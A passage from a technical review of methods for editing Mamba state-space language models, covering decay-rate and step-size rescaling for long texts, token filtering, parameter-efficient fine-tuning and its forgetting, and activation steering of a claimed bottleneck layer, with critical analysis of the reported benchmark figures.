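This growth is too gradual to account for the measurements. Under the theorem's assumptions, doubling the text raises the norm by at most 41%, and identical inputs at every token could at most double it. On PG19, the norm rose fivefold between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Some of that may come from the particular texts sampled, but the size of the increase suggests that the inputs or step sizes, which the theorem holds fixed, had changed too, perhaps because earlier layers were already malfunctioning.

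In Lu and colleagues' notation, λ is exp(−ΔA), so scaling Δ changes the spread of λ just as much as scaling A does. This contradicts their argument that adjusting Δ changes how quickly the state converges without addressing the root cause, which they identify as that spread. The write term gives a better reason to treat Δ and A differently. When steps are small and inputs are independent, the squared state size is roughly proportional to Δ/A. Lowering Δ and raising A both shrink the state, but lowering Δ lengthens the model's memory, while raising A shortens it.

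That difference can help separate the two explanations. In their first experiment, Lu and colleagues used constant factors of 2 and 3, which kept the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2's perplexity from exploding on long texts. If they multiplied A itself, the model improved while forgetting faster, which would be strange if forgetting were the main problem. They also note that some of MambaExtend's fitted factors are above 1, which speeds up forgetting too.

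### One constant for every length

The simplest lasting edit of this kind multiplies A by the same constant in every layer and at every input length. The table shows Lu and colleagues' perplexity results on PG19.

| Model | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1.4b, unedited | 9.67 | 10.23 | 11.43 | 17.46 | 59.77 | 444.09 |
| Mamba-1.4b, constant on A | 44.68 | 53.46 | 59.56 | 63.51 | 75.86 | 114.44 |
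| Mamba-2.8b, unedited | 8.66 | 9.42 | 22.78 | 91.43 | 202.20 | 508.88 |
| Mamba-2.8b, constant on A | 28.80 | 33.93 | 39.80 | 69.37 | 162.77 | 355.77 |
| Mamba2-1.3b, unedited | 9.52 | 10.54 | 25.49 | 115.65 | 634.32 | 1479.45 |
| Mamba2-1.3b, constant on A | 11.12 | 11.83 | 12.47 | 12.71 | 12.85 | 13.22 |

The edit does Mamba-1.4b far more harm than good, making it worse at every tested length except the longest, 64,000 tokens. Perplexity there falls to about a quarter of its old value but is still too high for the model to be useful, and at 2,000 tokens it more than quadruples. Mamba-2.8b improves from 16,000 tokens upwards but also gets much worse on short texts.

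The change works far better on Mamba2-1.3b. Perplexity rises 17% at 2,000 tokens, but the model then works almost equally well at every length up to 64,000. That could be a good tradeoff for someone who mostly processes books. The paper doesn't explain why the change harms Mamba-2 so much less. Its coarser decay rates, one per head, might be part of the reason.

Skipping unimportant tokens instead of rescaling produces a milder version of the same trade-off. DeciMamba uses a token's average Δ to measure its importance and, while the model reads the prompt, keeps only the highest-scoring tokens in the layers that reach furthest back. LongMamba works only on global channels, where the state neither fades nor takes in anything new when a token's Δ is below a cutoff. Ye and colleagues set the cutoff from five Pile sequences so that total decay over a long text matches total decay over one of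 training length. Neither method changes stored weights.

In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, DeciMamba raised Mamba-1.4b's perplexity from 9.67 to 11.45 at 2,000 tokens and lowered it only at 32,000 tokens and above. LongMamba raised Mamba2-1.3b's perplexity from 9.52 to 10.12 at 2,000 tokens but lowered it at 4,000 and above, where it reached 13.55 at 64,000. Ye and colleagues, who developed LongMamba, found an improvement at every length they tested.

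Filtering can also hurt particular tasks. Ye and colleagues applied LongMamba to Zamba2-1.2B, a hybrid model, and tested it on RULER, a set of synthetic long-text tasks. At 16,000 tokens, the average score rose from 7.0% to 31.6%, but the score for picking out a text's most frequent words fell from 13.7% to 0.7%. Skipping tokens could plausibly interfere with counting them. Ben-Kish and colleagues found that DeciMamba improved scores on most LongBench tasks but lowered them for summaries of meetings (from 8.2 to 7.1) and chats (from 8.6 to 7.3).

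The label "global" also covers channels that forget quickly. A channel qualifies if enough of its old state survives 2,000 tokens, but the threshold for Mamba-1.4b was 10⁻³⁰, which includes channels that lose half their content about every 20 tokens. Ye and colleagues chose the threshold based on accuracy on LongBench-E, a version of LongBench balanced by length, and then reported an average increase from 8.4% to 17.3% on the same benchmark.

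### Factors fitted for each length

Calibrated factors give much lower perplexities. These PG19 figures also come from Lu and colleagues, and the Δ rows are from their rerun of MambaExtend.

| Model and scaled quantity | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1.4b, Δ | 4.69 | 3.89 | 3.83 | 3.55 | 5.31 | 1648.0 |
| Mamba-1.4b, A | 5.31 | 4.31 | 4.13 | 6.88 | 14.94 | 19.13 |
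| Mamba-2.8b, Δ | 4.25 | 3.80 | 3.63 | 5.25 | 87.00 | 60.00 |
| Mamba-2.8b, A | 4.44 | 4.31 | 5.63 | 8.94 | 12.75 | 40.00 |
| Mamba2-1.3b, Δ | 4.34 | 3.69 | 3.44 | 5.00 | 14.94 | 27.50 |
| Mamba2-1.3b, A | 4.38 | 3.78 | 3.44 | 3.28 | 4.03 | 4.72 |

In the original Mamba models, scaling Δ works better than scaling A up to 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, sometimes by a wide margin, and then fails badly. In Mamba-2, the two methods perform almost equally up to 8,000 tokens, after which scaling A is clearly better. Results on the passkey test were similar. Scaling Δ did slightly better in small Mamba models, while scaling A did better in the larger ones and in nearly all the Mamba-2 models. On seven LongBench tasks, the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 averaged 8.8 unedited, 13.6 with Δ scaled and 15.0 with A scaled.

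The value of 1,648 reflects the search more than it reflects Δ. Setting all 48 factors to 1 would have given the unedited model's value of 444, so the search chose factors that were much worse than no edit. Azizi and colleagues report 16.12 for the same model, dataset and length.

The results at 2,000 tokens are odd in the other direction. Calibration appears to cut perplexity roughly in half at the length the models were trained for. Going from 1.4 to 2.8 billion parameters only lowers perplexity from 9.67 to 8.66, so a much larger gain from adjusting 48 numbers would be surprising. In Azizi and colleagues' own Pile results, calibration at 2,000 tokens lowered Mamba-1.4b's perplexity from 4.34 to 4.31, which is far more believable.

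One possible cause is an overlap between calibration and test texts. Azizi and colleagues took their 20 samples from the training set and measured perplexity on the test set. Lu and colleagues also specify 20 samples, of the matching length, but neither the main text of their paper nor its appendix gives the samples' source or explains how they computed perplexity. According to the README for their code, users clone MambaExtend and copy the modified files into it, so the scripts may use MambaExtend's data split, but the README doesn't confirm this.

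Even complete overlap couldn't explain the size of the gain. Lowering perplexity from 9.67 to 5.31 saves 0.86 bits per token, or about 35,000 bits over 20 samples of 2,048 tokens. Forty-eight factors stored as 32-bit numbers contain only 1,536 bits, far too few to hold that much information about the samples.

A mismatch in measurement is more likely. Ben-Kish and colleagues, for instance, compute perplexity only on the last tokens of each window, which gives higher values than averaging over all of them. If the comparison mixes the two methods, its rows aren't on the same scale. For calibrated Mamba-1.4b on PG19, Azizi and colleagues report perplexities of 14 at 16,000 tokens and 14.34 at 32,000, while Lu and colleagues report 3.55 and 5.31. Those lower values look more like Azizi and colleagues' results on the Pile, 3.62 and 4.81.

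The comparison between A and Δ may still be valid despite this problem, since both use the same calibration procedure. But the problem makes the apparent improvement on short texts unreliable, along with any exact claim about how far calibration beats the unedited model or the filtering methods.

Because the factors are fitted again for each length, the six columns of each row come from six differently edited models. A user would have to know the length of a text before the model starts processing it, and switch to the matching factors. Keeping the original weights for short texts would avoid any harm on them, but then the edit would no longer be one lasting change. Neither scaling paper reports perplexity on a 2,000-token text with factors fitted for 64,000 tokens. The closest evidence is the passkey test, which used a single set of factors for lengths from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens.

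### The same trade-off in training

The conflict between short and long texts may come from training. Rathjens, Schiewer and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction*, using pictures of handwritten characters so that they could see what the model had retained. They fed small Mamba models random 4-by-4-pixel patches of a picture, then asked for the contents of chosen locations. During training, the number of patches varied from 1 to a maximum, usually 1,024.

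Reconstructions improved until sequences reached about twice the maximum training length. By about four times the maximum, the reconstructions were worse than guessing the average patch. Extra layers improved them but didn't delay this collapse. Models trained on longer sequences collapsed later but did slightly worse on short ones.

The models had also learned to work at different speeds. In one test, each model processed 16,384 patches from one picture and then the same number from a second. Halfway through the second picture, a model trained on up to 1,024 patches showed only that picture, while a model trained on up to 4,096 still showed traces of the first. A state that changes slowly helps when much more input is coming, but it takes longer to make early patches available.

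Rathjens and colleagues then began each sequence with a token giving its length. This improved reconstruction across the training range, and the step sizes now varied with length, which they barely did in the ordinary model. But beyond the training range, this version deteriorated sooner than the ordinary one. The result supports the idea that no single speed suits all lengths, and gives some reason to expect length-specific factors to work better than one constant.

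These tiny eight-block models were trained from scratch on unordered patches, and nobody rescaled their A or Δ. Rathjens and colleagues also cite the two scaling papers as evidence that length-specific factors help on both short and long texts, but the evidence for short texts is the doubtful halving at 2,000 tokens.

### Abilities left untested

Perplexity, passkeys and LongBench all measure what these methods set out to improve. None of the four papers on scaling and filtering reports a test of general knowledge, such as MMLU, or of factual recall from short prompts. They also don't report KL divergence from the original model on ordinary text, or how many previously correct answers changed. Apart from passkeys at 1,000 tokens, the scaling papers report almost no results on texts shorter than 2,000 tokens, which include most questions people ask a chatbot.

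Factual recall is the most worrying omission, given Endy and colleagues' evidence that slow-fading channels carry facts about a subject even in short prompts.

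## Training a small group of parameters and freezing the rest

Back-propagation, which fitted some of the per-channel scaling factors for long texts, can also help teach a model a new task. Training starts with examples, such as customers' questions with good replies, and a loss that is high when the model gives those replies a low probability. Back-propagation computes how the loss would change with each parameter. Gradient descent then moves the chosen parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and leaves the others unchanged. These two steps repeat.

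Frozen blocks keep their weights, but their inputs can still change as other parameters are trained. Their outputs can therefore change on any text, including text unlike the training examples. The loss also has no term for other tasks, so it doesn't penalize changes that damage performance on them.

*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) defines forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data. In its experiments, replaying pretraining text during the new training greatly reduced forgetting. Some forgetting remained because a model's capacity is limited, and the amount also depended on how the model was optimised. The methods below for state-space models train only on the new task.

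### Sparse Dimension Tuning

The usual way to train a language model with few resources is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes a matrix W and learns two thin matrices whose product it adds to W. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

In *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of State Space Models*, Galim, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that LoRA worked well on Mamba's projection matrices but less well on the parameters that produce A, B, C and the step size. They proved that, in a simplified layer, training an input projection can reproduce any change to the weights that produce B, C and the compressed step-size signal, but not a change to A, so they looked for a better way to train A.

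They start with a lemma about S4, an older state-space layer in which the step size, B and C are the same at every token. In one channel, an input from k tokens ago contributes to the output in proportion to

Σ_i b_i c_i a_i^k

where a_i is the fraction of state entry i that survives each token, and b_i and c_i control writing and reading. Only the product b_i c_i matters, so changing either factor is enough. To turn a frozen layer into a target layer with no more entries than it has, the lemma pairs entries of the two layers in the cheapest way and adds up three counts:

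- unpaired entries of the frozen layer, each of which needs one change to silence it
- pairs in which a differs
- pairs in which the product bc differs

Suppose the frozen layer's entries have (a, bc) values of (0.9, 2), (0.5, 1) and (0.2, 3), and the target's have (0.9, 2) and (0.6, 1). To match the target, only two of the layer's nine parameters have to change. The second entry's a changes from 0.5 to 0.6, and the third entry's b or c changes to zero.

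This count isn't always the minimum, contrary to the lemma. Turning (0.9, 1) and (0.5, 1) into (0.9, 2) counts as two changes, but raising 0.5 to 0.9 is enough, because two entries with the same a add up. Such coincidences should be rare in trained models.

The lemma's goal, which is to make the layer match the target on every input, matters more for side effects. An entry stays frozen because it already suits the new task, whether or not an old task depends on it. When Galim and colleagues extend the result to whole models, their proof turns off the channels that the target doesn't use, which would erase whatever those channels did before.

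The lemma suggests sorting channels, and then the state entries within them, into three groups: zero, trainable and frozen. In practice nobody knows the target layer, so Sparse Dimension Tuning (SDT) finds the trainable group with a trial run:

1. Train all the state-space parameters briefly, usually on 500 batches of examples.
2. In each layer, rank the channels by how much their decay factors changed, and freeze the 99% that changed least.
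3. Rank the state entries in the remaining channels the same way, and freeze 75% to 95% of them.
4. Return every parameter to its original value.
5. Train the selected entries of A and the selected channels' columns in the part of `x_proj` that produces B and C. Train the output projection with LoRA at the same time.

An earlier version also set the channels and entries with the smallest decay factors to zero. The final version drops that group, since training can bring a parameter to zero if that helps.

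In Mamba-130m, 1% is about 15 of the 1,536 channels in a layer. Training these channels directly affects the other 1,521, because all channels share B_t and C_t. Changing a channel's column alters how its input contributes to those shared vectors, which changes what the frozen channels write to and read from their states. The ranking also doesn't protect old tasks, since a channel that changes a lot in the trial run may be important for them too.

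The table compares SDT with applying LoRA to the state-space parameters. Both also use LoRA on the output projection and train similar numbers of parameters, for example 0.18% and 0.16% of Mamba2-1.3b. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks. In DART, the model writes text from structured data, and in Spider, it writes database queries that answer English questions.

| Model and task | LoRA | SDT |
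|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130m, GLUE | 80.8 | 81.1 |
| Mamba-130m, DART (METEOR) | 70.2 | 70.5 |
| Mamba-1.4b, Spider | 83.5 | 84.5 |
| Mamba2-1.3b, Spider | 72.4 | 84.2 |
| Jamba, 319 million parameters, GLUE | 65.5 | 67.7 |
| Jamba, 52 billion parameters, Spider | 90.7 | 89.8 |

Most of the gains are small, and each figure is the best of three settings. The one large gain is on Mamba-2, which needed a modified procedure because its single decay rate per head leaves no state entries to rank. The modified procedure trains all of A and chooses dimensions of B and C by their size.

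The comparison leaves out LoRA on the projections alone, which did about as well as LoRA on everything in the same team's first benchmark, so it can't show that SDT improves on the simpler method. The closest test used a small S4 image classifier, which scored 78.0% with SDT and 77.6% with LoRA on the projections alone.

### Learned starting states and offsets

Initial-state tuning leaves all the weights alone and learns h_0, the recurrent state before the first token, which is normally zero. Applying the update equation t times gives

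h_t = (everything written by the text) + exp((Δ_1 + … + Δ_t) A) h_0

The factor multiplying h_0 shrinks with each token, so a learned starting state fades like any other old content. With A = -1, step sizes of 0.1 leave 0.7% of the starting state after 50 tokens, while step sizes of 0.001 leave 95% after 50 tokens and 14% after 2,000.

Prefix tuning, which places learned vectors before the text, has the same weakness. Galim and colleagues prove that in S4 any such prefix is equivalent to some starting state. A prefix can match every possible starting state only if it has at least as many tokens as a channel has state entries.

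State-offset Tuning, from Kang and colleagues, instead adds C_t h′ to the readout y_t at every token, where h′ is a learned constant. The block doesn't store h′ in the state, so no decay factor multiplies it, and its contribution changes from token to token only because C_t does. A simpler version adds a learned vector y′ directly to the readout. In Mamba-130m, y′ has 36,864 parameters across all layers, and h′ has 16 times as many.

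Adding y′ is much like adding a steering vector learned from examples by gradient descent. But y′ enters before the gate and the output projection, so it adds W_o(g_t ∘ y′) to the residual stream, which varies with the gate. The contribution of h′ varies with both the gate and C_t.

The next table combines results from Kang and colleagues and from Galim and colleagues. Both groups report the same figures for full training. The share of parameters trained is in brackets.

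| What is trained | Mamba-130m, GLUE | Mamba-1.4b, Spider | Mamba-2.8b, Spider |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 80.5 | 66.2 | 71.8 |
| Output projection, with LoRA | 80.5 (0.34%) | 61.8 (0.17%) | 67.0 (0.14%) |
| State-space parameters, with LoRA | 78.3 (0.92%) | 56.3 (0.46%) | 63.9 (0.38%) |
| Decay parameters A | 78.4 (0.46%) | 51.1 (0.23%) | 56.6 (0.19%) |
| Step-size and convolution biases | 77.9 (0.06%) | 51.3 (0.03%) | 59.9 (0.02%) |
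| SDT without LoRA | 63.7 (0.51%) | 19.8 (0.26%) | 14.0 (0.21%) |
| Starting state h_0 | 77.4 (0.45%) | 51.8 (0.23%) | 59.7 (0.19%) |
| Offset h′ | 78.5 (0.45%) | 57.4 (0.23%) | 65.0 (0.19%) |
| Offset y′ | 77.7 (0.03%) | 53.0 (0.01%) | 63.1 (0.01%) |

The offset h′ beats the starting state in every column, as the equations suggest. Kang and colleagues compare it only with methods confined to the state-space part of the block, and it performs best among them. LoRA on the output projection performs better still, with fewer trained parameters. Kang and colleagues ran each experiment once and reported the best epoch on the validation data, so differences of a point or less mean little.

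SDT's poor scores without LoRA suggest that LoRA on the output projection was responsible for much of SDT's performance in the earlier comparison, though Kang and colleagues also used different settings. The very small groups do surprisingly well. Training only the biases of Mamba-130m, 0.06% of its parameters, raised its average GLUE score from 41.0 to 77.9. In Mamba-2, however, training only the decay rates gave 21.5% on Spider, perhaps because there are so few of them. The best offset on the same benchmark was a low-rank version of h′, which scored 60.5% with 0.35% of the parameters.

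Neither paper measures forgetting or tests a tuned model on a task it wasn't trained for. Their scores show how well a model can learn a task when only one group of parameters is trained, but not the side effects of that training.

### Forgetting when most weights stay frozen

Experiments on transformers don't settle whether training only a few parameters limits forgetting. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, an older language model, on several tasks in turn. Average forgetting was 19.9% with all weights trained and 0.6% with LoRA, but LoRA also ended with lower average accuracy, 59.5% against 64.5%. In *Slimming Down LLMs Without Losing Their Minds* (2025), parameter-efficient training of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model cut its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 33.5% to 3.7%. Its score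 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, stayed at about 45%. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026) concludes that the amount of forgetting can't be predicted from the training method alone.

For state-space models, the evidence comes mainly from hybrids. In *S0 Tuning*, Young (2026) used about 48 correct solutions to programming problems to learn starting states for Qwen3.5-4B, which combines attention with Gated DeltaNet layers. On 84 other problems from the same benchmark, accuracy rose from 48.8% to 72.2%, while LoRA on the attention layers reached 61.5%. In FalconH1-7B, which uses Mamba-2 layers, the two methods tied at about 72%. In a separate comparison on Qwen, an offset at every token raised accuracy by 27.1 points, slightly more than the 23.5 points from a starting state.

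Young also counted problems that got worse after training. In one of ten LoRA runs, 14 problems got worse while accuracy rose by 3.6 points, or three problems, so about 17 must have improved. Training a starting state in all the recurrent layers made four problems worse in a single run. Restricting it to the last third of those layers made none worse but roughly halved the gain. When Young gave LoRA as many trainable numbers as the starting state, average accuracy on the skill being trained fell by 15.5 points, even though the original weights were frozen.

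On tasks outside the training set, the starting state raised Qwen's scores on two maths tests, by 4.8 points on MATH-500 and 2.8 on GSM8K, and left its Spider score unchanged. These results are encouraging, but they don't cover general knowledge or recall from long documents.

A starting state can change a whole answer even after most of its influence has faded. By the last token of the prompt, its influence on Qwen's predictions had fallen to 0.03% on Young's measure, a ratio of KL divergences. Yet in 23 of 27 newly solved problems, the first character of the answer was different. Young attributes this to a small remaining bias that changes the model's choice of first character, which then affects the rest of the answer. But a tiny bias can only change choices that were nearly tied, and 23 near-ties would be surprising. The absolute change may therefore be larger than the ratio suggests.

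Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) test forgetting most directly in *Where Should LoRA Go?*. They trained one type of component at a time in two small hybrid models, using 2,000 examples of code, chat or maths, then ran the same benchmarks on every version. The table shows percentage accuracy when they trained only the recurrent layers. The ARC-Challenge benchmark tests school science.

| Model and training | MMLU | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
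|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1-0.5B, untrained | 51.8 | 38.3 | 74.3 | 33.0 |
| Code | 51.8 | 32.0 | 72.9 | 32.6 |
| Chat | 51.8 | 48.8 | 73.9 | 30.7 |
| Maths (GSM8K) | 52.3 | 46.9 | 72.9 | 30.5 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, untrained | 48.2 | 29.7 | 73.2 | 41.6 |
| Code | 47.9 | 10.2 | 73.6 | 39.7 |
| Chat | 48.8 | 24.2 | 73.2 | 38.3 |
| Maths (GSM8K) | 48.8 | 14.8 | 73.2 | 45.1 |

In Falcon, this training adjusted less than 0.5% of the parameters. Borobia and colleagues applied LoRA to the Mamba-2 input projection but not to `conv1d` or `out_proj`. Training on code lowered the maths score by 6.3 points, while LoRA on attention alone raised it by 0.8. The maths test had at most 256 questions and each model was trained once, so chance could explain Falcon's drop, but it is much less likely to explain Qwen's fall from 29.7% to 10.2%.

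The paper attributes the difference between the models to their layout. Falcon runs attention and recurrence side by side, whereas Qwen alternates them, so changing a recurrent layer in Qwen alters the input to attention. This explanation is plausible, but the models also use different kinds of recurrent layer, and there is only one model of each layout. Training on code hurt Qwen's maths wherever the adapters were placed, with scores between 7.8% and 22.7%, so the damage wasn't specific to recurrent layers. It also lowered Falcon's maths score in five of six placements.

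GSM8K is the only benchmark in the table that requires a written answer, and its scores changed far more than those on the multiple-choice tests. Some of the drop may come from a change in how the models write out solutions. The steady MMLU scores are weak evidence that nothing else changed, because Borobia and colleagues don't report how many individual answers switched between right and wrong.

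The nearest evidence for a pure state-space model comes from continued training that wasn't confined to a small group of parameters. In *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* (2025), training Mamba-2.8b on paraphrased text raised HellaSwag from 49.5% to 64.8% and improved most other scores, but lowered LAMBADA from 69.1% to 67.0%.

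## Finding and amplifying a bottleneck layer in Mamba

Mohan and colleagues (ICML 2026) tried to improve Mamba without training its weights or targeting any particular fact or task. They looked for a layer that limits the model, then multiplied that layer's activations by constants. They report gains on six benchmarks and trace the bottleneck to one group of parameters, `dt_proj.bias` in layer 20 of Mamba-130m. They also argue that a map of the model's parameters lets people change how it handles sequences "without disrupting unrelated computations". The studies of decay rates and fine-tuning mostly did not test for such disruption.

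### Splitting weights into components

The map relies on parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may be spread over many neurons in several layers, but they contend that a single vector of weights implements it. Removing that vector should change the output on questions about the sky without changing it on inputs that don't use the fact, so such vectors would be useful for editing models.

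Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) learns components that sum to the network's weights. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output, then runs the network with only the k highest-scoring components. Training pushes this reduced network towards the original's output and penalises components that span more layers or matrix ranks than necessary. Each component is as large as the whole network, so the method takes a lot of compute, and its results depend heavily on k.

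Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, introduced a cheaper method, SPD. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces,

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

and uses a small trained network to predict the importance g_c of each piece on each input, from 0 (the model doesn't need it) to 1 (it does). During training, SPD multiplies each piece by

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

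where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g_c = 1 always keeps its full strength. A piece with g_c = 0 can end up anywhere between zero and full strength, so the output stays the same only if the model really doesn't use that piece on that input. The loss penalises any change in the output, any gap between W and the sum of the pieces, and large values of g_c. Training therefore favours decompositions in which most pieces are unnecessary most of the time.

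In a toy network that stores five features in two dimensions, SPD had 20 pieces available and used five, one per feature. Those five matched the true features in direction, and their lengths were within about 1%. In another toy network, APD split an output matrix into 100 components, while SPD found a single block of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD got this wrong because k was poorly chosen. Even in a tiny network, a badly chosen setting can produce components that don't correspond to separate mechanisms.

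Later work applied SPD to larger networks. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied it to GPT-2-small and found pieces related to concepts such as "golf" and "basketball". Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a complete four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters and, as a proof of concept, edited the part that predicts emotions by hand. They replaced SPD's random masks with masks chosen to do as much damage as possible, because random ones can miss a harmful combination. They point out that no earlier application of SPD had measured this or covered a full language model.

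Mohan and colleagues' preprint had appeared two months earlier, but its use of SPD is unusual because it reports statistics for whole layers and weight tensors and doesn't describe any rank-one pieces of Mamba. One could compute most of those statistics without decomposing anything.

### Why layer 20 stood out

Mohan and colleagues measured several properties of the 24 layers of Mamba-130m, including entropy (how diverse a layer's representations are) and effective rank (roughly how many dimensions those representations use).

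| Layers | Effective rank | Entropy | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–18 | 5.85 | 1.04 | 2.0 |
| 19 | 6.25 | 1.02 | 2.30 |
| 20 | 7.59 | 1.19 | 2.63 |
| 21 | 6.49 | 0.92 | 3.59 |
| 22–23 | 6.43 | 0.70 | 11.66 |

Layer 20 has the highest entropy and effective rank. Its gradients were about an eleventh the size of layer 19's, and ablating it gave a KL divergence of 813, compared with 1.0 for each neighbouring layer. The paper concludes that layer 20 is a bottleneck, which forces varied information through a small set of parameters. On their slides, Mohan and colleagues place a similar bottleneck at 83% to 90% of the depth of five Mamba models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

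*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification Circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) also reports a bottleneck late in Mamba. It studies sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary", and finds that layer 39 is a key bottleneck for the names. In a 48-layer Mamba, that would be next to layer 40, where Mohan and colleagues place the bottleneck of the 370-million-parameter model. But a layer can be essential for passing names along without limiting how well the model performs, so this finding is not a reason to amplify layer 39.

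In a finer analysis, Mohan and colleagues attributed much of the layer 20 bottleneck to `dt_proj.bias`. They reported that ablating it gave a KL divergence of 813 and changed 45% of predictions, although its gradients were very small and its measured effect hardly varied. They concluded that training had fixed this "master gate" early and that the rest of the network then adapted around it.

They also sorted the model's weight tensors into five modules. The coefficient of variation in the table is the standard deviation of a module's effect divided by its mean, so a low value means a steady effect.

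| Module | Contents | Mean effect | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output projection | `out_proj` | −41.45 | 0.13 |
| State-space core | `A_log`, `D`, `conv1d`, `x_proj`, `dt_proj` | −41.35 | 0.45 |
| Input processing | Token embeddings, biases, `conv1d` of layer 7 | −41.42 | 0.96 |
| Input projection | `in_proj` | −41.42 | 0.47 |
| Temporal gate | `conv1d` bias of layer 0, `dt_proj.bias` of layer 20 | −41.54 | 0.11 |

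They report almost no interaction between the modules. They argue that this map allows control without disruption, because people can use it to find the parameters responsible for a behaviour and change only those.

### The steering procedure

The intervention itself works on activations:

1. Choose the layer with the largest entropy spike, which is layer 20.
2. For each text, take a weighted sum of the layer's activation vectors over all tokens. The weights come from the attention-like form of the state update and reflect each token's influence. The result is a vector of 768 numbers. The authors call these "activation subspaces", but each is a single coordinate.
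3. Keep the coordinates that vary most across a large collection of texts, and call them "Delta-sensitive". In Mamba-130m, 668 of the 768 passed the threshold.
4. Set each of these coordinates to zero in turn, and measure how often the model's top prediction for the next token is right on the Pile.
5. Multiply the 435 coordinates whose removal lowered accuracy by more than 2% by 5. Multiply the 155 whose removal made little difference by 2. Leave the other 78, whose removal helped, as they are.

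The factors were tuned once per model, by searching between 0.1 and 100 on 50,000 samples from the Pile, and then used on every benchmark. The six benchmarks cover factual questions (TriviaQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), multi-step questions (MuSiQue), instruction following (IFEval) and long texts (RULER).

Across seven models, the average improvement was 8.27%, or 23.0% counting only the cases that improved. In Mamba-130m, steering raised the score for finding a detail hidden in a text from 84% to 92% and RULER's question-answering score from 66.7% to 76%.

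Mohan and colleagues then redesigned the architecture to remove the bottleneck and trained the new model, Stable-Mamba, from scratch. It averaged 81.7% on RULER, compared with 78.3% for steered Mamba-130m and 72.6% for the original. Ablation at layer 20 gave a KL divergence of 52 instead of 813. They took this as confirmation that the bottleneck had been limiting Mamba's performance.

### What the procedure multiplies

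The paper is unclear about which part of the block the factors act on. The published algorithm applies them through a forward hook, a function that alters activations as the model runs, but a diagram in the appendix marks `dt_proj` as the steered component. Those would be very different interventions, because changing `dt_proj` alters the model's memory.

The dimensions suggest that the steering used the hook. Mamba-130m's residual stream has 768 numbers per token. Inside a block, that width is multiplied by what *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits* calls the expansion factor, which makes it 1,536, so `dt_proj.bias` has that many entries. The steered coordinates have indices from 0 to 767, which fits the block's output.

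The hook doesn't change any stored weights, although multiplying a block's output by constants is equivalent to scaling rows of `out_proj`. For a given text, it also leaves layer 20's step sizes, decay rates and recurrent state unchanged. A gain from this procedure is therefore not evidence that `dt_proj.bias` is a good place to intervene.

The selection doesn't isolate the step size Δ either. A coordinate counts as Delta-sensitive if it varies a lot between texts, whatever the cause. The paper doesn't change Δ at this stage or check whether the coordinate changes with it. It even applies the procedure to Hyena, a long-convolution language model with no step size.

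The procedure also amplifies most of the layer, multiplying 590 of 768 coordinates (77%). The published index lists add up to 768 rather than 668 because one group reported to have 27 members lists 127. If the experiment used those lists, it amplified 690 coordinates (90%).

### How large the gain was

The tuning results on the Pile are much less impressive than the benchmark averages. The search tried 17 factors, multiplying all 590 coordinates by the same factor each time. The table shows next-token accuracy for 10 of these factors and for the unsteered model.

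| Factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37.0% |
| 1 (unsteered) | 47.0% |
| 1.5 | 43.0% |
| 2 | 47.4% |
| 3 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 47.2% |
| 5 | 48.5% |
| 7 | 47.0% |
| 10 | 47.0% |
| 20 | 41.6% |
| 100 | 28.7% |

The best factor gained 1.5 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 4 points when the factor went from 1 to 1.5, then recovered at 2. It's hard to see why a slightly stronger layer would do more harm than a much stronger one. If the dip is noise, the noise is larger than the gain, and picking the best of 17 factors would favour a lucky result. The final combination of 5 and 2 doesn't appear in the search.

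Amplifying the chosen coordinates at layer 20 left accuracy on IFEval unchanged at 72.5%. Steering layers 18, 19, 21 and 22 lowered it to between 59% and 69%. Within layer 20, steering random coordinates gave 67.0% and uniform steering gave 61.5%. The choice of layer and coordinates seems to matter here, but only because the chosen ones did not reduce accuracy.

Elsewhere in the paper, Mohan and colleagues report that Mamba gained most on IFEval, at 17.5%, but they also give its average gain over all six benchmarks as 23.32%. An average can't be higher than the largest value in it. One figure could be a relative gain and the other a gain in percentage points, but they don't explain the discrepancy.

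In the conference abstract, Mohan and colleagues attribute the 8.27% gain to five models, not seven. The 23.0% figure leaves out cases in which steering made no difference, some because the model already scored near the maximum, and leaving them out raises the average. On the slides, Mohan and colleagues describe both gains as improvements in next-token accuracy, but IFEval normally measures the share of checkable instructions that a model's answer follows.

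The long-text tests also used short texts. RULER used 1,000 tokens, LongBench v2 used 256, and Long Range Arena, a set of tasks that includes document retrieval and image classification, used 100. All are shorter than Mamba's training texts, so the tests can't show whether steering helps with the deterioration beyond the training length.

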